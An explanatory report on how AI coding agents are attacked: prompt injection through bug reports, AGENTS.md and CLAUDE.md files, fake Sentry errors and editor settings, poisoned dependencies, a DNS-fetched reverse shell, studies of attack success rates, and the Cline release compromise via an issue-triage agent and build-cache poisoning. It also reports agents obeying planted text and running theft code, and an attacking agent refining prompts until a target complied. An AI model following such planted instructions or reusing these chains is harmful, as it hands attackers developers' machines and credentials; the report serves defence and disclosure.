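# Security risks of AI coding agents: prompt injection, poisoned dependencies and unsafe automation

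## How coding agents work and how outsiders reach them

AI coding agents are programs that use a language model to do software work. Given a task in plain English, an agent reads the project's files, edits them and runs commands, using the results to choose its next step until the task is done. Well-known examples are Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Cursor. Maloyan and Namiot (2026) date this kind of tool to 2024 in *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants*. Earlier assistants completed lines of code or answered questions in a chat window, and a bad answer had no effect until a person copied it into a project.

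An agent removes that step. It also reads a lot of text that strangers can write, such as bug reports, documentation and web pages, and it downloads code that strangers have published. Its commands run with the permissions of a developer or of a company's build system. Someone with no access to a machine may therefore be able to get a command to run on it by writing text that an agent will read.

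Every coding agent consists of a language model and an agent framework. The model takes in text and produces text, but it cannot open a file by itself. The framework is the ordinary program around the model that supplies the tools, loads the settings and determines which actions need a person's approval. Anthropic calls this program a harness. Claude Code is the harness, and Claude is the model inside it. Some attacks on coding agents manipulate the model, while others don't involve it at all.

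### One bug fix, step by step

Suppose a developer types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts", an example that Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* follows from start to finish. The framework builds a prompt around this request before sending it to the model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agent, Codex, does this. The prompt begins with general instructions and a list of available tools, followed by a message explaining which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission. Next comes standing guidance that Codex gathers from several places, including instruction files in the project such as AGENTS.md. The prompt ends with a note on the current folder and then the developer's request.

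Each message has a role that indicates how much weight its content should have. From most to least weight, the roles are system, developer, user and assistant. Codex gives standing guidance, including the contents of a repository's AGENTS.md file, the user role. Requests from the person using Codex have the same role, so anyone who can change that file can add instructions to the prompt that rank equally with that person's requests.

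The model now replies with either a final message or a tool request. In Anthropic's example, it requests a shell command, `npm test`. The framework runs the command, adds the output (three failures) to the prompt and sends everything back to the model. On the next turn, the model requests the contents of `auth.ts` and its test file. On the third, it requests an edit and another test run, and all three tests pass. The fourth reply contains no tool request, so the loop ends. A larger job can take dozens of turns. If the developer had directed the agent to a bug report on GitHub, the framework would have added the report's text to the prompt just as it added the test results.

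The model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so Codex resends the whole conversation each time. A sentence in a file that the agent read on turn two is therefore still in the prompt on turn twenty, when the model may be choosing commands unrelated to that file. Once the prompt grows too long, the framework replaces the history with a shorter version. Anthropic warns in its documentation that this can remove a limit the user stated in conversation, such as "don't push".

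### Instructions and data in one stream

The model receives all of this as a single sequence of text fragments, usually called tokens (unrelated to the access tokens described below). The role labels are also tokens in this sequence. In prompt injection, an outsider exploits this arrangement by writing text that the model treats as an instruction from its user or operator.

Programmers often compare prompt injection to SQL injection, in which a visitor types database commands into a web form. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C considers the comparison dangerous. A program can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's input separately, so that the database engine never interprets the input as a command. Language models have no equivalent protection, because they only predict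 the next fragment of text from the ones before it. David C prefers to describe the model as a "confused deputy", an older term for a privileged program that someone without those privileges tricks into acting on their behalf. Ordinary confused deputies can be fixed, but he calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to limit what a fooled model could do.

Maloyan and Namiot credit indirect prompt injection to Greshake and colleagues, who described it in 2023. The attacker plants an instruction in material the model will read later, rather than addressing the model directly.

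Developers train models to rank the roles and to treat tool output as information only. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, examined how the role labels affect a model internally. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five role labels and trained a simple classifier to recover the label from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the label's effect. They then ran it on a short conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model with public weights. With the correct labels, the classifier gave the model's own reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning. The figure was 83% with every label removed and 85% with the whole conversation labelled as user text. The probability therefore depended on the wording of the passage and hardly at all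 on its label.

Ye and colleagues found that, across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifier measured the least confusion about roles to 70% where it measured the most.

How often current models follow planted instructions depends on who is attacking. In one of Ye and colleagues' tests, an agent with a shell and a file of secrets had to summarise a web page containing a hidden order to upload the file. The plain order worked at most 2% of the time on every model except gpt-oss-20b, where it worked 26% of the time. When the planted text also imitated the model's own reasoning, the rates rose to between 56% and 70%. Newer models do better on tests with fixed attacks. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an evaluation that the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs, with 72 scenarios run ten times each.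 No attempt succeeded against three recent Claude models with Claude Code's automatic checks on, and 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with the comparable checks in Codex. But nobody had tuned those attacks to the models being tested. Ye and colleagues cite 2025 work in which people who could keep adapting their attacks succeeded close to 100% of the time against models with near-perfect benchmark scores.

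*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes most methods for separating instructions from data as best-effort heuristics, and leaves open whether full separation is possible. A low attack success rate is useful, but an attacker who can keep posting bug reports needs only one to work.

### Approval prompts and the modes that switch them off

When the model requests a command, the framework can ask the user for approval before running it. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the user must approve most edits, shell commands and network requests. In bypassPermissions mode, nearly everything runs immediately without approval, and Anthropic states that this mode gives no protection against prompt injection. In Auto mode, a separate model, the classifier, reviews riskier actions in place of the user. Recent versions of Claude Code start interactive sessions in Auto mode.

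OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two controls on what Codex can do. The first is a sandbox, enforced by the operating system, which by default lets commands write only to the project's folder and temporary directories and blocks network access. The second is an approval policy, which determines when the agent must ask before going further. A single flag disables both controls.

Approval prompts work only if users read them. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start in bypassPermissions mode. Most prompts concern harmless commands, so the 97% figure alone is weak evidence of carelessness. Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with one showing a plainly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate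 fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published these numbers to justify a change of default, and the testers were working in a test environment, where people may take less care than with their own files. Those caveats don't easily explain the decline over a session, which suggests that prompts protect users least on long jobs, the ones for which people most want agents.

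### Whose privileges a command carries

A command has the permissions of the account that runs it, which on a laptop is usually the developer's own. In Manual mode, Claude Code's file tools need approval to work outside the project folder, but Anthropic notes that an approved shell command can write anywhere the user's account can. It can generally also read any file the account can, and developers' machines hold tokens, which are secret strings that let anyone who has them act as an account or service. A thief who copies a token needs no password and can use it from another computer long after the agent has stopped.

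Agents also run unattended in workflows. A workflow is an automated job, here usually in GitHub Actions, that starts when something happens in a repository, such as a new issue or a proposed change. GitHub gives each job a token for the repository, with permissions that the maintainers can narrow or widen. The maintainers may add other secrets, such as the token that publishes their software. If the workflow starts an agent whenever anyone opens an issue, a stranger can put text into the prompt of an agent that has the maintainers' privileges. This happened before the tampered release of the coding agent Cline. No user is present to approve actions, so the maintainers must set the permissions correctly beforehand. Claude Code has a mode for such jobs that refuses every action that would otherwise need approval.

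Keeping secrets out of the agent's reach also protects them. OpenAI's cloud version of Codex provides configured secrets while the environment installs its dependencies, then removes them before the agent starts. Anthropic's cloud sessions keep the GitHub credential on a separate server, which adds it to outgoing traffic. An agent that has been tricked can still misuse the access it has during the session, but it cannot leak a credential that is not on its machine.

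### Three routes in

Outsiders can reach a coding agent by putting instructions in text it reads. For example, a stranger files a bug report containing a comment that the web page does not display, which tells the agent to look up the user's private keys and quote them in its reply. When the developer asks the agent to fix the bug, the agent fetches the report, including the hidden comment, and the model may follow or ignore the instruction. Maloyan and Namiot list many other places where such instructions can appear, including instruction files, code comments, package descriptions and the tool descriptions supplied by an MCP server (a program that gives agents extra tools). In each case, the attack works only if the model follows the instruction, and the framework may still block the resulting command.

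**Settings the framework executes.** Claude Code reads a settings file from the project folder so that a team can share one configuration. The file may define hooks, commands that the framework runs automatically at set moments. In *Caught in the Hook*, Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) put a hook in a repository's settings that would open the calculator at the start of a session. On launch, Claude Code displayed a prompt asking whether they trusted the folder, and its wording implied that the tool would seek permission before executing anything. They agreed, and the calculator opened with no further prompt. When they used the MCP server settings instead, the command ran while the trust prompt was still on the screen. The framework ran both commands without involving the model. Anthropic fixed the hook problem in August 2025 with a clearer warning, and in September it stopped MCP servers from starting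 before the user approves. The Miasma worm also relied on code that runs when someone opens a project.

**Code the agent installs.** Most software depends on packages from a registry, a public store such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python. A package can include an install script, which runs automatically during installation unless the package manager or the user has disabled such scripts. Suppose the tests in auth.ts fail because a package is missing, so the agent runs the usual install command. The registry supplies a new version of a dependency, which an attacker published the night before using a stolen token. Its install script copies the tokens on the machine. This attack needs no prompt injection, and a careful developer would have run the same command. Claude Code's auto mode allows the agent to install dependencies that the project already declares. This is reasonable because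 little would work without them.

A defence against one of these routes may not protect against the others. Training a model to resist injected text doesn't stop a malicious hook, because the framework runs hooks without going through the model. A good warning when the project opens stops the hook, but doesn't protect against malicious instructions in a bug report filed later. Pinning a dependency to one exact version keeps out a new poisoned release, but doesn't protect against the bug report either. Approval prompts let a person catch an odd command that the model requests, but approving an install command also approves every script it runs, which the person hasn't seen.

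Sandboxes protect against more kinds of attack, since the same restrictions apply to an injected command and an install script, but their coverage varies. Bolin points out that the Codex sandbox applies only to the shell tool that Codex provides, and that tools from MCP servers must enforce their own limits. According to Anthropic's *Claude Code power user customization*, hooks in Claude Code run in the user's local environment with the user's permissions. The auto mode classifier's protection is also limited. Claude Code strips tool results from the requests it sends to the classifier, so text from a hostile web page cannot reach it directly, but those requests include the project's CLAUDE.md file, which a stranger may have written if the repository was cloned.

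Attackers can also combine these routes. Maloyan and Namiot describe a flaw in GitHub Copilot that Microsoft patched in August 2025. Text planted in an issue or a code comment caused the model to change the editor's settings file, which Copilot could write to by default. The change turned on automatic tool approval, so any later injected command ran without the user being asked to confirm it.

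## Instructions planted in files, setup steps and error reports

Ordinary setup notes can lead a coding agent to run an attacker's command, even without instructions hidden in a web page. In June 2026, 0DIN, a Mozilla team that runs a bug bounty for AI systems, published a demonstration in which Claude Code fetched and ran an attacker's command while setting up a project that contained no malicious code.

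### A repository with nothing to find

*Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (Hall and Engelbrecht, 2026) starts with a developer who copies the link to a public repository and asks Claude Code to get the project running. The project, Axiom, looks like a tool for deploying software. Its setup notes list two commands. One installs the required packages, and the other initialises Axiom and must run once before anything else will work. Claude Code reads the notes and installs the packages. When it tries to use Axiom, the program stops with an error that names the initialisation command. Claude Code runs that command, as it would after any other error with a documented fix.

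The command starts a short setup script, which looks up a configuration value in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of domain names. The value is stored in a TXT record, which holds free text set by the domain's owner, in this case the attacker. The script runs that text as a command, which opens a reverse shell, a connection from the developer's computer to the attacker's server that lets the attacker run further commands with the developer's permissions. The attacker can then take any tokens in the developer's environment and install a way back in before the connection closes. The developer sees only two messages on the screen, one that Axiom is initialising and one that the environment is ready.

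The harmful command was in the DNS record, so a reviewer searching the repository would not have found it. Everything in the repository resembles something found in legitimate projects. Many programs need initialising before first use, helpful error messages include the fix, and setup scripts often fetch configuration from elsewhere. A scanner that compares files with known malware would find no match. The attacker can also leave a harmless value in the record while people inspect the project and swap in the command later, without any change to the repository's history.

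Hall and Engelbrecht go too far when they write that no scanner would ever catch the attack. The script contains a line that runs whatever text an outside server returns, and a strict reviewer could object to that line without knowing what the record held. But some legitimate installers also download text and run it, so the line alone doesn't prove bad intent.

The repository gave Claude Code even fewer signs of an attack, since it contained no text addressed to an AI agent or telling it to ignore its user. A person following the same notes would have typed the same command. Training a model to resist injected instructions therefore helps little here, and an approval prompt would have shown only the initialisation command, not the script it ran or the text in the DNS record.

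The demonstration shows that this chain can work, but Hall and Engelbrecht don't report a success rate, the model version or the permission mode. They recommend that agents show users what a setup command will really run, including any script it calls and anything the script fetches. The agent would then have to run exactly the text it displayed, because the attacker can change the record between display and execution. A sandbox with no network access would have stopped the attack regardless of the model's output. A developer setting up a new project would probably need network access to install packages, but a sandbox that allowed connections only to the package registry would still have blocked the reverse shell.

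### An AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder

Other attackers address the agent openly. In October 2026, Forever Security reported an AGENTS.md file in a Downloads folder with instructions meant to make Codex install a malicious package.

Codex gives the contents of AGENTS.md the same priority as the user's requests, so it matters who can put that file in the folder. In a shared project, colleagues can review changes to the file, but a Downloads folder has no such review, and browsers save files there from any website. If someone starts Codex in that folder, perhaps to sort documents or unpack an archive, the prompt could contain a stranger's instructions before the user types anything.

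Unlike 0DIN's attack, this one works only if the model follows the planted instructions. An experiment in *GitInject* (2026) suggests that a model is more likely to do so when they appear in an instruction file. The experiment used a workflow that runs Claude Code on pull requests, which are proposed changes to a repository. One attack tried to manipulate the agent's approval of a change, and the other tried to make it leak a token. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote ten rewordings of each attack, and each rewording was tested once in CLAUDE.md, Claude Code's instruction file, and once in the pull request's description. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the model, all 20 attempts from the instruction file succeeded and all 20 from the description failed. The test covered only one workflow and one model.

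NVIDIA's AI Red Team found that a malicious dependency could inject instructions into Codex through AGENTS.md. NVIDIA points out that an attacker with a compromised dependency already has a form of code execution, so the injection's benefit to the attacker is influence over what the agent does afterwards.

With its default settings, Codex should have to ask the user before it downloads a package. A request to install something unrelated to the job is easier to judge than Axiom's initialisation command. Users who have switched off both the sandbox and the approvals don't see this request.

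### Agentjacking through error reports

Sentry is a service that collects error reports from running websites and apps. A website includes a public key in its page code so that visitors' browsers can report crashes. The key can submit reports but cannot read them, so Sentry documents it as safe to publish. But anyone can copy the key and report an error that never happened.

Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes an attack on coding agents through fake error reports, which Tenet calls agentjacking. The attacker submits a fake error to Sentry with a "Resolution" section written in the style of Sentry's own advice. When a developer later asks an agent to fix the open Sentry issues, the agent fetches them through Sentry's MCP server, which returns the attacker's text along with the genuine reports. The "Resolution" section contains a command that runs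 a package from npm, and the agent runs it with the developer's permissions. The package can then send out the developer's cloud keys, GitHub tokens and git credentials.

Planted text in an error report is hard to reject because the developer has asked the agent to resolve the error, and the report appears to contain the fix. An order to upload a file would stand out far more in a page the agent was only summarising. *CARI* (2026) offers some evidence that the setting itself matters. It placed identical malicious text in several parts of an agent's work, including a debugging document and a log of the current failure. The developer's request directed the agent to the right place each time, so the model always saw the text. Success rates still differed widely between settings, in tests of GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 15 trials per condition.

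Tenet found 2,388 organisations whose public keys would accept injected errors. These are possible targets, because a fake report can affect an organisation only if its developers have connected an agent to Sentry. Tenet also reports that more than 100 agents acted on injected errors in what it calls controlled testing, and that it confirmed execution at real organisations ranging from independent developers to Fortune 500 companies.

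Press accounts also give a success rate of 85%, but they differ on which agents it covers. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* applies it to Claude Code, Cursor and Codex together, while Forkast gives it for Claude Code alone. Until that is settled, the figure is better treated as evidence that the attack often works than as the rate for any particular agent.

According to The Next Web, Tenet told Sentry about the problem on 3 June. Sentry acknowledged it but declined to fix the cause, calling it "technically not defensible", and added a filter for one string. An attacker can get past such a filter with different wording. Sentry has a point, though, because an error tracker must accept arbitrary text from the public to work. Instructions to the agent can't replace a fix either, because in Tenet's tests agents ran the code even when their prompts told them to ignore untrusted data.

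Tenet calls the attack invisible to every security control and concludes that only a check at the agent's runtime can catch it. Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* notes that Tenet specialises in securing autonomous agents, so the company has an interest in that conclusion. Firewalls and malware scanners may well not flag a developer's computer for running an npm package. But the agent's framework can ask for approval first, and a user who reads the prompt can question why a bug fix needs an unfamiliar package. A sandbox that allows only known network addresses would stop the package from sending the secrets out, even if the agent had followed the report and the user had approved the command.

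In August 2026 Tenet extended the attack to a chain of two agents. SecurityWeek reports that Sentry's own agent, Seer, read a crafted error report and proposed the fake fix as its own. A coding agent that trusted Seer then ran the attacker's code. Because the fix reached the coding agent as a proposal from Seer, a rule to distrust error reports would not have applied.

Tenet also had an AI agent devise the attack by testing it on another agent in a lab. The attacking agent used each refusal to learn more about what wording the target would accept, and revised its text until the target complied.

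### From a file edit to a command

Since these attacks end in a command, an obvious defence is to let agents edit files freely but make them ask before running anything. The IDEsaster disclosures of December 2025 described how an injected file edit can bypass that rule by using an editor's ordinary features to run a command.

A code editor checks code for mistakes while the developer types, formats it and runs the project's routine tasks, often by starting other programs. Settings files in the project can determine which programs it starts. These features are older than coding agents, and their designers could assume that a developer had chosen the settings.

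Suppose an attacker uses injected text to get an agent to change the editor's code-checking setting so that it points to a program the attacker has placed in the project. The framework treats this as an ordinary file edit, so it doesn't ask for approval. The next time the editor checks the code, it runs the attacker's program. The agent never requested a command, and sandboxing its shell doesn't help because the editor runs the program outside the sandbox. If the repository already contains the altered settings file, as with the Miasma worm, the attacker doesn't need the model.

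Frameworks can close much of this gap by requiring approval for changes to settings files. These files need more protection than the rest of a project because an injected edit to them can turn off approval prompts, as in the Copilot flaw.

Source code is harder to protect, because writing it is the agent's job. In *Your AI, My Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) planted instructions telling an agent to write a harmful command into a project's main program file and then run the file. In 277 of 314 tests (88%), the resulting file contained the malicious pattern. Blocking the agent from running the file would only delay the harm until the developer ran it, as developers normally do after an agent changes a program. The study did not measure how many developers would notice the added command before running the file.

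### Measuring how often agents fall for it

Demonstrations show that an attack is possible, and in three experiments researchers tried to measure how often such attacks succeed. Liu and colleagues, who ran their main tests in 2025, planted written instructions in rule files. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Payload*, planted harmful code in repositories and varied what the user asked for. Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Trojan Horse*, built a system that kept revising the planted code until an agent missed it.

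| | Liu and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted material | Instructions in a rule file | Code in a setup or test file | Disguised code on the path of the user's task |
| Agents | Cursor and GitHub Copilot | Mainly Codex, also OpenCode and Claude Code | Codex, Claude Code, OpenClaw and DeepSeek's agent |
| What counts as success | The agent runs a command that matches the planted one | Stolen data reaches a test server | At least one version of the poisoned repository causes the harm |
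| Attempts | One per instruction and set-up | One per combination | About 5 to 8 per repository |
| Success rate | 41% to 84% | 8.6% to 45.5% by task, for Codex with GPT-5.4 | 71.6% overall |

Liu and colleagues took five Cursor rule files from a popular public collection and paired each with a real project. They added one of 314 instructions to the rules and asked an agent to refactor the project according to those rules. The agents could run commands without approval. The instructions came from Atomic Red Team, an open library of commands that security staff use to test their own defences.

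With its model selected automatically, Cursor carried out between 66.9% and 84.1% of the planted instructions, depending on the project. On one TypeScript project, Cursor carried out 83.4%, while GitHub Copilot carried out 52.2% with Claude 4 Sonnet and 41.1% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. These models are now well out of date.

The headline figure of 84% covers actions of very different severity. Across the five projects, commands that only gather information, such as listing environment variables, succeeded 91.1% of the time, compared with 55.6% for commands that send data out. The scoring program also accepted partial matches. Liu and colleagues checked 339 results by hand and found that the program had classified 99.1% correctly, but only 89.6% of the successful attacks had run to completion.

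In a smaller test with 20 instructions, changing the developer's request made little difference, with 15 to 19 attacks succeeding each time. Changing how the rule file presented the command mattered much more. Of two versions with weaker framing, one succeeded once and the other never did. Even the agents of 2025 therefore didn't run every command they read, but an attacker who can test several wordings in advance can discard the ones that fail.

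Zhu and colleagues tested how much the user affects whether an agent runs poisoned code. They took 20 real repositories and added code that reads a file and sends it to a server they controlled. The code was either in plain view in a setup or test file, or in a script deeper in the repository that this file called. They combined these with four tasks, four styles of request and three sets of guidance for the agent, for a total of 1,920 runs of Codex with GPT-5.4, all with approvals off.

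The user's task had the largest effect on the success rate. The theft succeeded in 45.5% of runs when the user asked Codex to run the tests, 24.9% when the task was to set up the project, 14.8% when it was to add a feature and 8.6% when it was to fix a bug. The paper describes the spread as up to 4.5-fold, although its highest rate is about 5.3 times its lowest.

Exposure to the poisoned file explains part of this. For every task except setup, the poison was in a test file, and an agent that has to run the tests will run that file unless it notices something wrong. An agent fixing a bug may never run it. But exposure doesn't explain everything. In the runs without extra guidance, Codex read the poisoned file less often when running tests (72.3%) than when setting up the project (86.4%). Among the testing runs in which it read the file, the attack succeeded in 51.3% and Codex warned the user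 in 11.3%. For setup, those figures were 26.4% and 35.7%.

Zhu and colleagues describe an agent working on a poisoned copy of axios, a JavaScript library. While setting up the package, the agent read its configuration, spotted a suspicious install script and warned the user before running it. While running the tests, it treated the poisoned test file as a normal part of the test setup, ran it and continued fixing failures. The two tasks involved different files, so the example doesn't establish whether the agent was less cautious because of the task or because of how the file looked. It does fit the pattern in the larger sample, which suggests that running tests, the most routine request a developer makes, is risky.

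Very terse requests lowered the attack's success rate from 25.8% to 20.5%. Zhu and colleagues suggest in one passage that a vague request makes the agent explore more thoroughly and find the poison, but conclude in another that the agent does less work. Their evidence favours the second explanation. In the case they examined, the agent took 37 actions instead of 52 and stopped before reaching the poisoned tests. Across the whole experiment, it also warned users slightly less often after terse requests.

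Written security rules did little to prevent the thefts. Zhu and colleagues gave some agents ordinary skills and others the same skills plus rules such as a ban on running unverified code. The rules raised the share of runs with a warning from 10.1% to 14.8%. The attack success rate fell from 25.5% to 22.3%, a difference within the margin of error. The warning often came after the code had run. Since a rule in the prompt can make an agent report a theft without stopping it, the framework has to block the action.

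Yang and colleagues built a system that puts far more effort into the attack. It first runs the target agent on a clean repository to learn which code a normal task will reach. A second model, acting as a security reviewer, ranks those places by how suspicious they look, and the system plants its code in the least suspicious one. If the agent notices the code, the system uses the agent's recorded reasoning to revise the disguise and tries again. It also keeps a record of what worked on earlier repositories.

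The system tried to steal data, delete files, replace security-sensitive values or install a backdoor. It eventually succeeded in 384 of 536 combinations of repository, goal and agent, or 71.6%. It succeeded least often against Claude Code with Opus 4.8, at 64.7%, but against that agent it still installed a backdoor in all 34 repositories it tried. The 536 combinations took 3,855 trials, or about ten for each success.

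In this experiment, how safe an agent appeared depended heavily on the attacker's effort. On DeepSeek's agent, a single attempt to steal data, made without studying the repository or the agent, succeeded 2.9% of the time. The full system, which represents a patient attacker with a copy of the agent to practise on, succeeded 76.5% of the time with the same agent, model and goal. For deleting files, the rates were 0% and 44.1%.

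The 84%, 45.5% and 71.6% can't be ranked or read as a trend because the experiments measured different things. Liu and colleagues tested whether agents obey an attacker's text, while the other two experiments tested whether agents notice hostile code as they do what their users asked. A rate per attempt also isn't comparable to a rate per repository after many attempts. The criteria for success differ too, since printing a list of variables counts in one experiment and only a completed theft counts in another.

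Yang and colleagues also replayed the 384 successful repositories on other agents and models, without further tuning. This pool contains only disguises that had already fooled some agent, so the replay rates overstate the danger of an average poisoned repository, but they are more useful for comparing agents and models. Attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded on average between 27.6% and 29.4% of the time in all four agent frameworks, while the rates for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Flash stayed above 49% in each. Replacing GLM-5.2 with the newer GLM-5.3 roughly halved the rate, from 55.7% to 28.4%, but DeepSeek's V4-Pro did no better than V4-Flash.

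Changing the model moved the average by 22 to 31 points, and changing the framework moved it by at most 9.1. Yang and colleagues infer that security depends mainly on the model and that developers should choose the model first. Zhu and colleagues, however, found a large difference between frameworks. With GPT-5.4 and no extra guidance, the attack during testing succeeded 44.7% of the time in Codex and 13.1% in OpenCode. Neither comparison measured how much protection a strict sandbox would add, although the sandbox is the part of a framework most likely to stop a theft that the model has missed.

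The low attack success rates in the second experiment also call for caution, because some of the agents' apparent resistance may come from leaving work unfinished and never reaching the poisoned code. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 looked safest, with an attack success rate of 6.6%, but the paper's inventory of runs records no completed tasks for it in that setting. The inventory lists completion rates of 20.6% for OpenCode and 36.8% for Codex, although another table in the same paper lists 64.3% for Codex.

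## The Cline compromise: from an issue title to a tampered release

On 17 February 2026, someone used a leaked token to publish a tampered release of Cline, an open-source coding agent, on npm. The token had most likely leaked through another AI agent, which Cline's maintainers had set up to sort incoming bug reports. The security researcher Adnan Khan had warned them about that agent on 1 January. When he got no answer, he published *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026), which explained how anyone with a GitHub account could use the agent to take over Cline's releases.

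### An agent that anyone could start

Cline is available as an extension for code editors such as VS Code and as a command-line program. The company had recently celebrated five million installs. On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers added a workflow to respond to new GitHub issues. Whenever someone opened one, the workflow started Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.5, on a temporary machine.

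The maintainers had configured the workflow so that any GitHub user could trigger it, and had given Claude a shell and tools for editing files and fetching web pages. The workflow pasted each issue's title into the prompt among the maintainers' instructions, so text from any GitHub user could reach Claude as part of the request, not as tool output.

Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) admits that this arrangement was "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". Aikido Security had already published research on the same misconfiguration, which also affected other projects.

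### From the title to a running script

Khan worded his test titles like a tool's error message, followed by an instruction to install a helper package before continuing with the issue. The package's address began with the name of Cline's own repository but led to code that Khan controlled, so the package would have looked to Claude like part of the project it was helping to maintain. GitHub lets anyone add a commit to a fork, which is a copy of a project in another person's account, and then refer to that commit through the original project's address. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that the address keeps working even after the fork's owner deletes the fork.

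When Claude installed the package, npm ran its install script. As in the Axiom demonstration, the code behind the command was never in the model's context. *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default* (Gooding, 2026) reports that npm 12, released in July 2026, blocks dependencies' install scripts by default. That default would have stopped this version of the attack, although an attacker could have tried a title with instructions to run a different shell command.

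Khan tried the titles on a copy of the repository, using his own Anthropic account. He changed the workflow only to turn on debug logging. Claude ran the script every time, though Khan doesn't say how many times he tried.

A script running at this point still had little access to Cline's systems. The job's GitHub token could read the repository and write to issues, but it couldn't change any code. The only other secret the script could reach directly was the Claude API key. However, the triage workflow shared a build cache with the workflow that published Cline's nightly releases. The triage workflow's permissions didn't cover this cache, so someone reviewing them could reasonably have concluded that the worst outcome was a stolen API key and some vandalised issues.

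### Poisoning the build cache

Software builds tend to download the same packages every time. To avoid this, a job in GitHub Actions can save a folder to a cache under a name called a key, and a later job can restore the folder with that key. Workflows running on a repository's default branch, its main line of code, share one cache. In early 2026, any of these workflows could write to it, even one whose own steps didn't use caching.

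Cline's nightly workflow ran at about 2 a.m. UTC to build and publish a preview version. It restored the project's dependencies from the cache and later used Cline's publishing tokens. If an attacker had replaced the cached dependencies with malicious code, the nightly job would have run that code with access to the tokens. This technique, called build-cache poisoning, let an attacker move from a job with almost no privileges to one that could publish software, without changing the repository.

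Khan (2024) had already described the technique in *The Monsters in Your Build Cache*, after building a tool to find workflows that run strangers' code. Some of the workflows it found had a read-only token and no secrets, and he had at first counted these as false positives.

A job cannot overwrite an existing cache entry, and the triage job had no permission to delete one. However, each repository gets 10 GB of cache by default, and when it exceeds the limit, GitHub removes the entries that have gone unused the longest. An attacker could therefore fill the cache with junk until GitHub removed the genuine dependencies, then save poisoned ones under the same key. The attacker could work out the key because the workflow calculated it from a file in the public repository.

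Khan and Cline both write that GitHub removes old entries as soon as the cache exceeds its limit. GitHub's *New date for enforcement of cache eviction policy* (2025) instead describes a change from daily to hourly checks. With hourly checks, an attacker might have had to wait or open a second issue before saving the poisoned entries, but could still have finished before the next nightly build. Khan considers the old daily schedule a much greater hindrance. The switch to hourly checks, which GitHub made to control storage a month before Cline added its triage agent, therefore made the attack easier.

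GitHub has since closed this route. According to its *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026), jobs on the default branch can no longer write to the shared cache if an outsider can trigger them. Opening an issue on a public repository requires no special permission, so a triage job like Cline's should now be able to restore saved folders but not replace them.

### Why nightly tokens could publish production releases

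Cline's production release workflow didn't use the cache, and Cline told Khan that production releases also needed a maintainer's approval. Neither precaution would have stopped someone who had the nightly tokens, because those tokens could also publish production versions.

The VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX, the two stores that carry Cline's extension, tie each token to a publisher rather than to a single extension, and Cline published its nightly and production extensions under the same publisher. npm can limit a token to one package, but Cline released the nightly and production versions of its command-line program as the same package. Someone who stole a nightly token could therefore publish a production release from any computer and bypass the approval step, which existed only in Cline's own workflow.

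The extension tokens were more dangerous to lose because many editors update extensions automatically, and an extension runs with the developer's full permissions. Khan warned that a malicious update could reach millions of developers.

### Five weeks without a reply

Khan reported the problem on 1 January 2026 through GitHub's private reporting system and by email to Cline's security address. He emailed a developer at Cline on 8 January, sent the chief executive a direct message on 18 January and wrote to the company again on 7 February. He received only what appeared to be an automated reply with a ticket number. He published his findings on 9 February, and within about 30 minutes Cline had removed the triage workflow and begun replacing its tokens.

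The next day, an anonymous person emailed Khan, claiming to have Cline tokens for npm and OpenVSX that still worked. Khan passed this on to Cline, which replied on 11 February that it had revoked every publishing token and that users didn't need to do anything.

Cline was wrong to think it had revoked the exposed npm token. Someone there had deleted a different token and left the exposed one active. Staff had checked npm's organisation-wide token page, which listed no active tokens, but the exposed token didn't appear on that page. They could have found the mistake by trying to use the exposed token. An outsider had also told them, through Khan, that it still worked.

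### Version 2.3.0

At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. Cline found that the program itself was byte-for-byte identical to the previous release. The publisher had changed only the package's description file, raising the version number and adding a one-line install script. The script installed OpenClaw, a popular open-source AI agent that can run commands and open files on its user's computer. Cline released a clean version, 2.4.0, at 11:23 a.m., marked 2.3.0 as deprecated seven minutes later and revoked the right token. The tampered version had been the latest release for about eight hours.

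StepSecurity, a company that monitors package registries, flagged the release 14 minutes after publication. Likhith (2026), in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*, explains that version 2.3.0 came from a user account, while earlier releases had come through trusted publishing. With that method, npm accepts a short-lived credential from a particular GitHub workflow and attaches a signed record of where the package was built. Version 2.3.0 had no such record. Plate (2026), in *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw*, points out that Cline had turned on trusted publishing without turning off the older tokens, so anyone who had one could still publish.

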